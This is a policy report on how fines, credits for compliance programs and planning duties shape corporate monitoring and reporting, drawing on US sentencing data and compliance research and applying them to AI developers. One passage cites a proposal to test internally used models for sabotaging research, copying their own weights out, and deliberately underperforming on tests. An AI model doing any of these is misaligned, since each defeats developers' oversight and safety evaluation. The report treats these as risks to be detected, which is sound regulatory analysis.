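Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government detects each violation with probability 1/5. If the fine is F per violation, the expected penalty is 5 × 1/5 × F = F. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the company's own records help the government detect each violation with probability 1/2. The expected penalty is then 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. The company's expected costs are therefore lower without monitoring at any F, and the difference grows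 as the fine increases.

Monitoring deters some violations and exposes others, so the result depends on which effect is larger. In a second example from Arlen and Kraakman, deterrence is larger. Only two employees break the law under monitoring, and the government detects each violation with a probability of 1/3, so the expected penalty falls from F to two thirds of F. A large enough fine therefore makes monitoring worthwhile for the company, though the company still gains less from it than society does.

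Internal testing of an AI model creates a similar problem. Suppose a model has five dangerous flaws, each of which would be a violation carrying a fine of F if the company released the model, and the AI Office has a 1/5 chance of discovering each one. The expected penalty is then F. Thorough testing finds all five flaws but leaves records that raise the chance of discovery to 1/2 for any flaw that remains. If the company fixes two, its expected penalty rises to 1.5F. If it fixes three, the expected penalty returns to F, but the company has also paid for the tests, so it has to fix at least four to gain anything.

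Unlike Arlen's employer, a developer can find a flaw before release and fix it before any violation occurs. It therefore has little reason to avoid looking for flaws that are easy to fix. The incentive to avoid looking is strongest for dangers that the company doesn't know how to fix, or could fix only by delaying the release, and these may well be the most serious.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers collect evidence on whether the models they use internally are capable of harmful actions, such as sabotaging AI research or copying their own weights to outside systems. The evidence should account for the possibility that models deliberately do badly on tests. A candid report would help engineers and outside reviewers. It could also help the Commission show that a company knew about a danger, which matters because the AI Act fines only intentional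 or negligent breaches.

The Act partly prevents willful ignorance by requiring developers to evaluate the most capable models. A developer that runs no tests breaks the law even if its model is harmless. But a developer that has run the usual tests for biological and hacking risks has little legal reason to search for dangers nobody has listed.

California's law gives companies a weaker incentive to overlook incidents because, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out, it adds no new liability for harm that AI causes. Reporting an incident therefore carries fairly little legal risk. The report might still reveal that the company had broken its own safety framework, which the company can avoid by never noticing the incident.

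### Penalties in layers

One possible remedy is to bar the government from using a company's own findings against it. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would rely on such a promise, because officials who know that a violation has occurred can hardly investigate as if they didn't.

Another remedy is to punish a company only if it failed to monitor, investigate or report. This removes the incentive to avoid finding violations, since a company that did all three pays nothing. It also discourages programs that exist only on paper. In the first example, a company whose employees wrongly believe it monitors them has an expected penalty of only 3 × 1/5 × F, or 0.6F. Announcing a program without running it is therefore the cheapest option, at least until employees realize they aren't being monitored. Basing the fine on whether the company really monitored makes this option expensive.

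But companies that pay nothing once they have met their duties to monitor and report no longer bear the full cost of their activities, so they do too much of whatever causes the harm. They also have less reason to take precautions that no court could specify, such as changing how they pay and promote managers. Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend that every company pay something for a violation, and that a company pay more if it failed to monitor or report.

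The next table applies their formulas to invented numbers. Each violation does $100 million in harm. The chance of detection is 1/2 with monitoring and 1/5 without it, and the government has a 1/4 chance of discovering a violation that the company found and hid.

| | Reports what it finds | Hides what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors properly | $200 million | $800 million |
| Doesn't monitor properly | $500 million | $2 billion |

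A company that monitors, finds nothing and acts in good faith also pays the lowest amount if a violation later comes to light. If it monitors, it commits three violations and its expected penalty is 3 × 1/2 × $200 million = $300 million. If it doesn't, it commits five and its expected penalty is 5 × 1/5 × $500 million = $500 million. The company therefore monitors if doing so costs less than $200 million, which equals the harm from the two violations that monitoring prevents. It gains nothing by hiding a violation, because a 1/4 chance of paying $800 million has the same expected cost as paying $200 million for certain. In practice the government would set the fine for hiding somewhat higher.

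The AI Act has no equivalent of the $200 million, because a provider that took proper care pays nothing. The Commission could create the upper layers by fining concealment much more heavily than an honest failure. But for a company with $50 billion in revenue, the 3% ceiling is $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion fine in the table.

The scheme works only if officials can distinguish real monitoring from monitoring done for show. Arlen and Kraakman are fairly optimistic about this. A court can review a brokerage firm's library of recorded calls, and it only has to decide whether one more measure would have been worth its cost, not work out the ideal program. They concede that human effort is harder to judge than equipment such as cameras and tape recorders. Model testing has the same difficulty. An outsider can confirm from logs that a test took place, but needs considerable skill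 to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous capability.

### Compliance as insurance

In *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, Laufer (1999) was less hopeful about rewarding companies for their compliance programs. He compared a program to an insurance policy. In his account, a company buys the cheapest one that will persuade prosecutors to treat a crime as the act of a "wayward" employee, because spending more brings no further protection.

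Laufer argued that compliance programs may lead to more crime because, like insurance, they can weaken the incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Once a company has shifted the blame to its employees, it has less reason to prevent violations, and senior managers may quietly tolerate them.

The small model gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose a mitigation credit for having a program cuts the fine from $1.5 billion to $300 million, whether or not the program works. With a = 1 and b = 3, safety spending falls from $1.4 million to about $0.2 million. If the company could earn the credit only through safeguards that work, it would have a reason to spend more on them.

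Laufer acknowledged that compliance programs lack most of the legal features of insurance. He wrote that moral hazard would not arise if the programs really changed companies' ethics or were more than a cover for managing legal risk. He thought moral hazard was likely because prosecutors and courts could not judge objectively whether programs worked. An AI developer can less easily blame low-ranking employees, since senior managers usually approve the release of a major model, but it might still cite its signed code of practice and an outside assessor's report as proof that it took proper care.

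### The case for requiring a plan

All these arguments assume that a company knows roughly what its risks are and decides how much to spend on them. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, and several coauthors don't start from that assumption. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash object to treating companies as rational "black boxes" that calculate their response to possible penalties. They argue that what happens inside a company matters, and that the law can try to change it directly.

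The approach is called management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) defines it as regulation that directs organizations to plan for a public goal but leaves them flexibility in how to reach it. For example, a regulator may require a food processor to identify each step at which contamination could occur, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, check that they are met and record the results, but let the company choose its own equipment.

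On this view, many hazards persist because no one is assigned to look for them. A manager who has to list every way a tank could rupture may discover a corroded valve that would cost $500 to replace and could cause an explosion. Once the valve is found, the company has reason to replace it even without the threat of a fine, because an explosion would cost far more. The written plan also names the person responsible, helps that person argue for a budget, and gives the next engineer a record of past failures. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, documentation makes safety work easier, so their own formula supports rewarding it.

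A duty to plan also answers Arlen's objection, at least in part, because a company that must search for hazards can't protect itself by not searching. It suits industries in which companies know much more than the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer use cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to argue that it can be effective where companies differ from one another and regulators have trouble measuring results. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning suggests that strong incentives are dangerous under those same conditions.

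AI seems to meet both conditions. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that fixed rules for AI are unrealistic, and they prefer a flexible "leash" in the form of management-based regulation. A rule requiring a particular filter might be out of date within months, but a duty to look for dangerous capabilities and deal with them would still apply to the next model. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks and California's required safety frameworks are both management-based.

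Supporters of the approach don't claim that a plan is enough. Coglianese and Crum compare it to a leash, which protects people only if someone holds the handle. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to intervene at several stages and that "good management" is an ambiguous standard. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, an earlier assessment of environmental policy, Coglianese and Nash expected the gains to be too small or unreliable to justify making such strategies society's main approach.

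The corroded valve is also a favorable example, because replacing it is cheap and clearly in the company's interest. If a developer's plan reveals a danger that only a two-month delay would fix, the company still has $1 billion to gain by ignoring it. Planning helps most with risks a company has overlooked, while the size of the expected penalty and the regulator's ability to check the model matter more for risks it has decided to accept.

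### What each side predicts

Both sides expect larger fines to produce more documents, compliance officers and committees, so counting these can't settle the dispute. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec and the sociologist Lauren Edelman have questioned whether such structures change conduct at all.

If Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem dominates, higher fines should improve whatever the regulator checks and do little for the rest. Models would do better on the tests named in the company's documents than on unannounced tests that outsiders devise. That gap should shrink when regulators start testing models themselves, even if the maximum fine stays the same.

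Arlen's argument implies that companies facing higher fines will do less testing beyond what the law requires and write down fewer of their findings, unless the law also penalizes them for failing to investigate. Laufer's argument implies that a company will take less care once it has earned its credit, for instance by signing a code or passing an audit of its program.

If Coglianese and Lazer are right, by contrast, companies that have to write plans should find more hazards than similar companies that don't, fix many of them, and so have fewer accidents. The improvement should be largest in companies that had never looked for hazards before, and it should fade if the regulator stops checking whether companies follow their plans.

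## The US organizational sentencing guidelines: thirty years of fine reductions for compliance programs

Since November 1991, US federal judges have been able to reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance program. This is the kind of mitigation credit that Laufer criticized, and courts have kept records of it for more than thirty years. The crimes are mostly fraud, pollution and price-fixing, so the record applies to AI companies only by analogy.

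The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency that writes guidelines for federal judges, put its rules for sentencing organizations in Chapter Eight of its manual. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), written by members of its staff, describes how it arrived at them. A first draft in 1986 offered two ways to set fines. One used the harm and the likelihood of detection, as economists recommend, and the other used the company's culpability and its ability to pay. The idea of rewarding compliance programs came up in later hearings. The agency hoped the final rules would give companies a "powerful financial reason" to set up programs that prevented crime.

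### How a judge calculates the fine

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2024), the judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a table amount that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Gain includes money saved, so if a defense contractor skips required product tests, its gain is what the tests would have cost. The judge may ignore gain or loss if calculating it would unduly complicate the case. The value of an AI developer's two-month lead would probably fall under that exception.

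The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 points and changes as follows:

- up to 5 points more if managers took part in the offense, condoned it or deliberately ignored it, with the most points for large companies;
- 1 or 2 points more for similar violations in the past ten years, and 1 or 2 for violating a court order or probation;
- 3 points more for obstructing justice;
- 3 points less for an effective compliance program;
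- 5 points less for promptly reporting the offense, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility, 2 points less for cooperating and accepting responsibility, or 1 point less for accepting responsibility alone.

Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. At 5 points they are 1 and 2, so a base fine of $100 million gives a range of $100 million to $200 million. Credit for an effective program lowers the score to 2, where the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8 and the range is $40 million to $80 million, a 60% reduction.

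The table shows how the same base fine turns out in other cases.

| Company | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| No managers involved, no credits | 5 | $100 million to $200 million |
| Same, with an effective program | 2 | $40 million to $80 million |
| Same, with no program, but it reported itself and cooperated | 0 | $5 million to $20 million |
| 5,000 or more employees, senior executive involved, no credits | 10 | $200 million to $400 million |
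| Same, but it reported itself and cooperated | 5 | $100 million to $200 million |
| Same, with credit for an effective program as well | 2 | $40 million to $80 million |

In the 2024 manual, $100 million is the table amount for offense level 37. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) has since adjusted the table for inflation, moving that amount to level 36 effective November 1, 2026. The ranges for a $100 million base fine stay the same.

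Reporting the offense earns a larger fine reduction than having a compliance program. A company in the third row already has the lowest multipliers, so a program would not lower them further, although the judge could consider it when choosing a fine within the range. The program mainly helps such a company because it may reveal the crime in time to report it.

The judge also adds to the fine any gain the company has not paid back. Suppose the $100 million base fine equals the company's gain, and it has repaid none of it. The company owes $200 million to $300 million without a program and $140 million to $180 million with one, so the saving shrinks to between 30% and 40%. This rule keeps a convicted company from profiting even after a large discount, as long as the fine stays within the statutory maximum. Under the AI Act's 3% ceiling, a company could still profit after paying its fine.

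### What makes a program "effective"

A company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct. The manual lists the minimum requirements. The company needs written standards, a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive responsible for it, and someone who runs it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board. It must try to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of authority. It must train its staff, monitor and audit their conduct, evaluate the program periodically, and let employees report suspicions without fear of retaliation. It must also reward compliance, discipline offenders, fix the program after a violation, and regularly assess which crimes its employees are most likely to commit.

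Most of this produces records. A judge can easily confirm that a company trained its sales staff, but the manual also requires the program to be "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct", which no training record can prove. The crime before the court doesn't prove the program ineffective either, because the manual states that one failure does not necessarily do so, though repeated misconduct of the same kind raises doubts.

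These requirements have become stricter. In 2004, after Congress ordered a review in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Sentencing Commission moved them from the commentary into a separate guideline. It also added a duty to promote an ethical culture, defined the board's role more precisely, and made training compulsory, including for top management.

A company loses the three-point credit if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it. It normally also loses it if a senior executive, the head of a unit with at least 200 employees, or someone responsible for the compliance program took part in the offense, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. If the person was a less senior manager with substantial authority, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise. Since 2004 this presumption has also applied to senior people in companies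 with fewer than 200 employees.

In 2010 the Sentencing Commission opened a way back for companies of any size. A company can now keep the credit despite a senior executive's involvement if it meets all of these conditions:

- the people who run the program report directly to the board;
- the program detected the offense before outsiders did, or were likely to;
- the company promptly reported it to the authorities;
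- nobody who runs the program was involved.

Senior executives usually approve major AI releases, so a developer under similar rules would often depend on this exception. If its leaders knowingly released an unsafe model, the company would have to report them to keep the credit. This demanding condition would stop executives from using a compliance program as cover for their own decisions.

### Eleven credits in thirty years

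Courts sentenced 4,946 organizations in fiscal years 1992 to 2021 and imposed nearly $33 billion in fines, according to Grilli and colleagues. The average fine was over $9 million, and the median was $100,000. Among organizations whose compliance program status was recorded, 89.6% had no program and 398 had one. Only 11 organizations received the credit for an effective program.

Most organizations sentenced under the guidelines were far smaller than a leading AI developer. Of these organizations, 70.4% had fewer than 50 employees, and only 6.4% had 1,000 or more. The fine reduction is unlikely to have had much effect on small firms that had never heard of it.

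Most of the 11 companies were small too, with six employing fewer than 50 people. In seven cases, the judge also raised the score because managers had been involved in the offense or tolerated it, so these companies must have somehow overcome the obstacles to the credit. None of the 11 had reported its offense to the authorities. The 2010 exception requires a prompt report, so it apparently produced no credits in its first eleven years.

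Organizations still rarely receive the credit. *Sentenced Organizations*, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's yearly fact sheet, lists one organization with an effective program among the 45 sentenced under the fine rules in fiscal year 2023, none among 31 in 2024, and one among 36 in 2025.

Compliance programs have become much more common among convicted organizations. The share that had one stayed below 20% every year until fiscal year 2018, then reached 58% in 2021, the only year it exceeded half. Part of the increase may come from a different mix of defendants, since large companies can more easily afford a formal program. Courts sentenced 304 organizations in 2000 but only 90 in 2021, and about 19% of those sentenced in 2025 had at least 1,000 employees, three times the long-run share.

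Judges probably examined far fewer than hundreds of compliance programs, so the 11 credits don't imply hundreds of rejections. The fine rules don't cover most environmental, food and drug, or import and export offenses, and courts applied them to only 49% of the organizations. In the other cases, judges had no culpability score to reduce. Even where the rules applied, a manager's involvement or a late report could rule out the credit before anyone assessed the program's quality. Managers' involvement or tolerance raised the score in 58.3% of these cases.

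The U.S. Sentencing Commission's table for 2025 puts all 35 organizations that did not get the credit under the heading "no compliance and ethics program", though some of them may well have had a program that failed to qualify.

### Three ways to reach the same 10%

Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective program "may be a contributing factor" in prosecutions of organizations. The 89.6% figure fits that explanation but fits others equally well. The invented examples below assume that courts convict 500 of 10,000 companies, and that 50 of those convicted have a program.

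| Explanation | Companies with a program | Offenders among them | Convicted among them | Companies without a program | Offenders, all convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs prevent crime | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 450 |
| Prosecutors spare companies with programs | 5,000 | 450 | 50 | 5,000 | 450 |
| Few companies have programs | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 9,000 | 450 |

In the first row, a program cuts the offense rate from 9% to 1%. In the second, companies with programs offend just as often as those without, but prosecutors let eight of every nine of those offenders off without a conviction. In the third, 5% of companies offend and are convicted whether they have a program or not. A researcher who sees only the 500 convictions can't tell these situations apart.

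The third explanation must account for at least some of the real figure, because many of the convicted organizations were tiny. The growing share of convicted companies with programs is ambiguous for the same reason. That share would rise as fast as the share in the whole economy if programs prevented nothing, and more slowly if they prevented crime or brought leniency. Telling these possibilities apart requires data on companies that were never convicted, which researchers have sought through surveys and statistical studies of compliance programs.

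### Arlen's case against the guidelines

In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, Arlen (2012) applied her earlier theory to Chapter Eight and argued that its discounts are too small to offset the higher risk of punishment companies face when they monitor, report and cooperate. She found the discounts least adequate for large companies whose managers committed the crime, although the government finds those crimes especially hard to detect without the company's help.

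The worked fines illustrate her point, using the middle of each range as the likely fine. If no managers were involved, a company that stays silent and is caught pays $150 million, while one that reports itself pays $12.5 million, so reporting is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is above about 8%. For the large company with an executive involved, the two amounts are $300 million and $150 million, so the chance has to be above 50%. If that company also received credit for its compliance program, its fine for reporting would fall to $60 million and the threshold to 20%. But it can't count on that credit, because a judge has to agree that the program was effective and that the 2010 conditions were met.

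The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, which weakens the incentive further because a company deciding whether to report a crime doesn't know whether the judge will follow them. Arlen also criticized the 2010 exception for rewarding a program only when it had detected the offense, since even a good program can miss a crime that a senior executive has carefully hidden.

Her main empirical evidence is a study she published with Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen in 1999, which found that crimes by publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect as before. If companies had begun to monitor seriously, they should have found and stopped crimes sooner. The study also found that judges imposed higher total penalties on such companies after 1991, so larger fines and a credit for compliance programs together did not shorten the crimes.

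This is suggestive evidence, but the study could measure only crimes that ended in conviction. If some companies began catching crimes early and avoided conviction as a result, those shorter crimes would be missing from the data. The study also predates the stricter requirements of 2004.

### The reward before trial

The best reply to Arlen is that companies care much more about whether prosecutors charge them than about a three-point credit after conviction, because a conviction can have consequences that cost more than the fine. Arlen makes a large part of this argument herself. In 1999 Eric Holder, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors in a memorandum to weigh a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. Prosecutors have since resolved many cases through deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file charges but drop them if the company keeps its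 promises, and non-prosecution agreements, in which they file none. Boeing obtained a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021, after two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed.

If the reward comes at this stage, companies with the best programs rarely reach sentencing, and 11 credits in thirty years is roughly what one would expect. Arlen reports that on average only about one convicted company a year had reported its own crime, which she takes as evidence that most companies that report themselves escape conviction. It could also mean that few companies report themselves. The Sentencing Commission collects no data on deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements, so its figures can't settle the question.

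However, prosecutors don't reliably reward compliance when they decide whether to charge a company. Arlen found that they still convicted some companies that had effective programs or had reported their own misconduct. In cartel and foreign bribery cases, they tended to reserve leniency for the first company to come forward, and in environmental cases they almost never used the agreements.

Prosecutors can also give credit for a program that did not exist when the crime took place. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* describes a non-prosecution agreement with the cash transport company Brink's, which had moved about $50.4 million across the U.S. border without registering as a money transmitter. Brink's agreed to forfeit $25 million, an amount that reflected credit for accepting responsibility and for setting up a new anti-money-laundering program. Such credit encourages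 a company to improve after it has been caught, but gives other companies less reason to build a program in advance.

The number of convictions fell to 80 in fiscal year 2024, then rose to 110 in 2025. *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the 2024 figure the lowest in three decades. Few convictions could mean that companies behave better, prosecutors sign more agreements, or prosecutors pursue fewer cases. Pursuing fewer cases would also lower the expected penalty, on which all these discounts depend.

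In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single charging policy for all corporate crime except antitrust. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the department offers to decline prosecution, with no penalty and no outside monitor, if a company reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly corrects the problem. The offer does not apply in aggravating circumstances, such as pervasive or especially serious misconduct, though prosecutors may still decline to charge. Having a good compliance program beforehand is not one of the three main conditions, but it helps, mainly by finding misconduct while the company can still report it voluntarily.

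Polinsky and Shavell's analysis implied that a company with a 5% chance of being caught needs a discount of more than 95% before it will report itself. A promise of no penalty meets that standard, but the discounts in the sentencing guidelines rarely do. Companies are promised less in what lawyers call "near misses", where they cooperate and fix the problem but their report doesn't count as voluntary or there are aggravating factors. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, such a company can expect a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years and 50% to 75% off the penalty. If it expects only this discount and would pay the full penalty if caught, reporting saves it money only when its chance of being caught exceeds 25% to 50%, depending on the discount. Large companies with pervasive misconduct therefore again have the weakest incentive to report.

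### How prosecutors test a program

The Justice Department has published guidance since 2017 on how prosecutors should judge a compliance program. Its three central questions are whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. The department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to consider the program both when the offense occurred and when they make the charging decision. A company that had a weak program at the time of the crime can therefore still benefit from improving it.

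A company can answer the first question largely with documents. The second requires evidence about budgets, staff and authority, such as whether a compliance officer has ever stopped a profitable deal. To answer the third, prosecutors look at how the misconduct came to light, how thoroughly the company investigated it, and whether it found and corrected the underlying cause. They also ask whether the company regularly tests and revises its program. The department's manual instructs prosecutors to find out whether a company has merely a "paper program", and describes that risk in almost the same terms as critics of paper compliance do.

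Prosecutors need expertise to tell the difference. By 2022 the department's Fraud Section had a specialized unit that included former compliance and defense lawyers, and a former chief compliance officer of a Fortune 500 company headed the Criminal Division. Even so, prosecutors usually examine a program after a crime, when they have emails, witnesses and a known failure to trace. A regulator that reviews an AI developer's safety program before anything has gone wrong has much less evidence.

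According to a review on the legal site Mondaq, the 2024 update added questions about AI, the resources of compliance staff and their access to data. Prosecutors ask how a company assesses the effect of AI on its ability to obey criminal law, whether it monitors its AI tools to make sure they are reliable and serve only their intended purpose, and what standard of human decision-making it compares them with. These questions apply as much to a bank that uses AI to screen payments as to the company that built the model, and none of them covers how much a model helps someone who wants to grow a virus.

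The older question of whether a program works in practice would be more useful to the AI Office. An official could ask a developer which of its last ten safety incidents its own monitoring found first, how long each went unnoticed, and what the company changed afterwards.

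## Surveys and statistical studies of corporate compliance programs

Researchers have also studied whether compliance programs prevent violations by surveying businesses, not just convicted ones, and comparing the violations of those with and without programs. These studies cover laws on workplace safety, pollution, discrimination and competition, and they apply to AI developers only by analogy.

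### Krawiec's case against rewarding programs

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec pointed out that US law in many fields reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show an "effective" compliance program. She found little evidence that such programs deter misconduct. A company can easily copy the visible parts of a good program, such as a code of conduct and a training course, and courts can hardly tell afterwards whether they worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce or avoid liability without changing its conduct. Honest companies have to adopt the same measures, because some employee will eventually break a rule and a company without a program faces harsh penalties.

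Krawiec explained this state of the law with the economics of incomplete contracts. Contracts and statutes both have gaps because nobody can foresee every event and because courts can't verify some things, such as how hard a person worked. After a legislature passes a vague rule, companies and their lawyers, consultants and personnel managers work out what it requires in practice. Companies prefer a reading that protects them at low cost, while consultants prefer one that creates a need for their services. One reading spreads through the industry, and courts and agencies often approve it because they lack the time and expertise to recognize when a reading is self-serving.

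She did not think that most managers were insincere, or that judges were trying to please business. Her argument applies wherever rules are vague and reviewers know less than the companies they review. The AI Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks meets both conditions. Other developers will probably copy the first risk assessments that the AI Office accepts, whether or not they are good.

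### How a policy becomes a legal defense

This had already happened in employment law. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defense in some cases where a supervisor had harassed an employee. The employer had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. Krawiec found lower courts that treated a written policy as enough, though the Supreme Court had never said it was. A Tennessee state agency won its case because it had a policy, a complaint procedure that the employee hadn't used, and a two-hour training session. In a case against the supermarket chain Publix, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court held that the company did not know of the harassment because she had not used the channels named in its policy.

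Edelman called the general process "legal endogeneity", meaning that organizations help to define the law that is supposed to govern them. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to accept an employer's policies and procedures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. Judges did so most often when the case depended on something inside the organization that they could not observe. Court opinions don't reveal which employers really discriminated, so the study can't measure how often the judges were wrong.

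The AI Office is better placed than those judges because it can test the model. If it only reads documents, it is in much the same position as they were.

The prospect of litigation can also make a program worse. Krawiec describes a diversity training session at Lucky Stores, a supermarket chain, in which managers gave examples of stereotypes. A court later admitted their remarks as evidence of discrimination. Lawyers then advised companies to avoid frank discussion in such sessions and to write training materials assuming that an opponent in a lawsuit would read them. An AI developer has a similar reason to keep its risk assessments bland.

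### Counting violations

Krawiec could find only three large studies that tested the kind of program the sentencing guidelines recommend. None found that it deterred violations.

The oldest study, by M. Cash Mathews (1987), covered 485 corporations and the actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980. Codes of conduct made little difference. Companies whose codes mentioned the firm's reputation, or required employees to sign statements of compliance, had more violations than others. Mathews suggested that executives of law-abiding companies may feel less need to convince anyone of their good reputation.

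*Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall and Wagner, 1997) studied 80 US industrial companies. Serious environmental violations were more common in less profitable industries, and a company's ethical climate mattered only in combination with other factors.

In the closest test, McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) followed companies over time and compared their compliance programs with their violations of federal workplace safety rules. The study measured every feature in the guidelines except the appointment of a particular person to run the program. The programs had no effect on violations overall. The only robust finding was that companies with more of the recommended features committed more willful and repeat violations, the types most likely to involve managers. The researchers speculated that some companies were using programs to hide their managers'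 part in deliberate violations, or to reduce the company's liability for them. Among the control variables, only financial performance mattered, with violations increasing as profits declined.

A more charitable explanation is that a company's own audit records can help safety inspectors prove that it knew about a violation. Inspectors call a violation willful if the employer knew about it or was plainly indifferent. A company with a bad safety record may also adopt a program because of that record.

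Better detection can even make a successful program look harmful. In Arlen and Kraakman's first example, monitoring cut a company's violations from 5 to 3 but raised the number the government could expect to detect from 1 to 1.5. A researcher who counted only detected violations would conclude that monitoring had increased violations. Comparing AI developers by the number of serious incidents they report will create the same problem, since the developer with the best monitoring may well report the most.

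Studies of ethics codes don't rely on official counts, but they have other weaknesses. In a 2001 study that Krawiec describes, Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. They could not give specific examples of a code changing what they did, and he concluded that codes did so only on "very rare occasions". However, people may not notice what influences them, and four companies are a small sample.

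Schell-Busey's *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that ethics codes, their enforcement, and support from top management each had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decisions and behavior. This is the best evidence against Krawiec's position, but it depends on the quality of the underlying studies. Krawiec had complained that many of the favorable ones asked people whether they believed codes mattered, or gave them hypothetical dilemmas in a laboratory. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* also calls programs "at least somewhat successful", relying on research by organizations that promote business ethics or advise companies.

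### Programs that never reach daily work

Sociologists use the word "decoupling" when a formal policy has little connection with what people in the organization do each day. A code of conduct is easy to decouple because a company can print it and carry on as before, while a rule that managers lose their bonus for ignoring a safety warning is much harder to decouple.

Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance management*, used a survey and archival data to study why companies choose integrated or easily decoupled ethics programs. Outside pressure tended to produce easily decoupled programs, while commitment by top managers could produce both. In a related article based on a survey of 254 large firms, they reported that 78% had an ethics code and that most had chosen the "lower cost, possibly more symbolic side of ethics activity". The companies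 described their own programs, and neither article shows whether companies with integrated programs broke the law less often.

Stevens, Harrison and colleagues examined how executives use ethics codes. According to a summary on Newswise, they found that pressure from customers, suppliers and shareholders works much better than pressure from regulators and courts. Under official pressure, companies often adopted policies without putting them into effect. The summary mentions Enron, whose ethics code ran to more than 60 pages.

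Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer protection law. Their 2006 article described the businesses' compliance systems as partial and often symbolic, but businesses that had experienced enforcement action had more elements of a system in place. In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), they found that having a formal system was associated with better handling of compliance in practice, though managers' values and resources also mattered. This result is more hopeful than Krawiec's, but it relies on businesses' own reports, and a business that has just faced a regulator has a motive to describe its system generously.

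Hui Chen, a former Justice Department adviser on evaluating compliance programs, and Eugene Soltes gave a practical reason for decoupling in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018). They argued that companies treat compliance as a legal exercise and measure what is easy to count, such as the percentage of employees who finished a training course. A 98% completion rate is useful in a meeting with a prosecutor, but it does not measure whether employees learned the rules or behaved differently. A company could instead test employees before and after the course, or check whether trained departments make fewer suspicious payments. The results might show that an expensive program had failed, and the company would then have that finding in its files.

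An AI developer can fall into the same habit by reporting how many hours its testers spent attacking a model. A better measure would be how often new testers get around the safeguards after the developer has fixed the known weaknesses.

### The chemical industry polices itself

The chemical industry let researchers study planning duties that carried no penalties. The industry had a poor public image after the deadly chemical disaster at Bhopal in 1984, and in 1989 its American trade association started a program called Responsible Care. Coglianese and Nash write that members had to assess their accident risks, write an emergency response plan, train their staff and inform the surrounding community. The program required no particular technology or level of performance.

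*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. It compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and products. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members reduced their emissions more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

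*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems with self-regulation. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from joining a program with a respected label, a problem economists call adverse selection. Members can also leave costly improvements to others and still share in the industry's better reputation.

King and Lenox could not assign companies to the program at random, so something else about the members may have slowed their progress. But a general decline in pollution can't account for the result. Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the whole industry had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

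In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable nonmember plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds. A plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, a duty to plan does much more to prevent losses the company would suffer itself, as in Coglianese and Lazer's example of the corroded valve, than to prevent harm to others. An AI developer would then plan more seriously against the theft of its model weights than against a small chance that a stranger uses the model to make a weapon.

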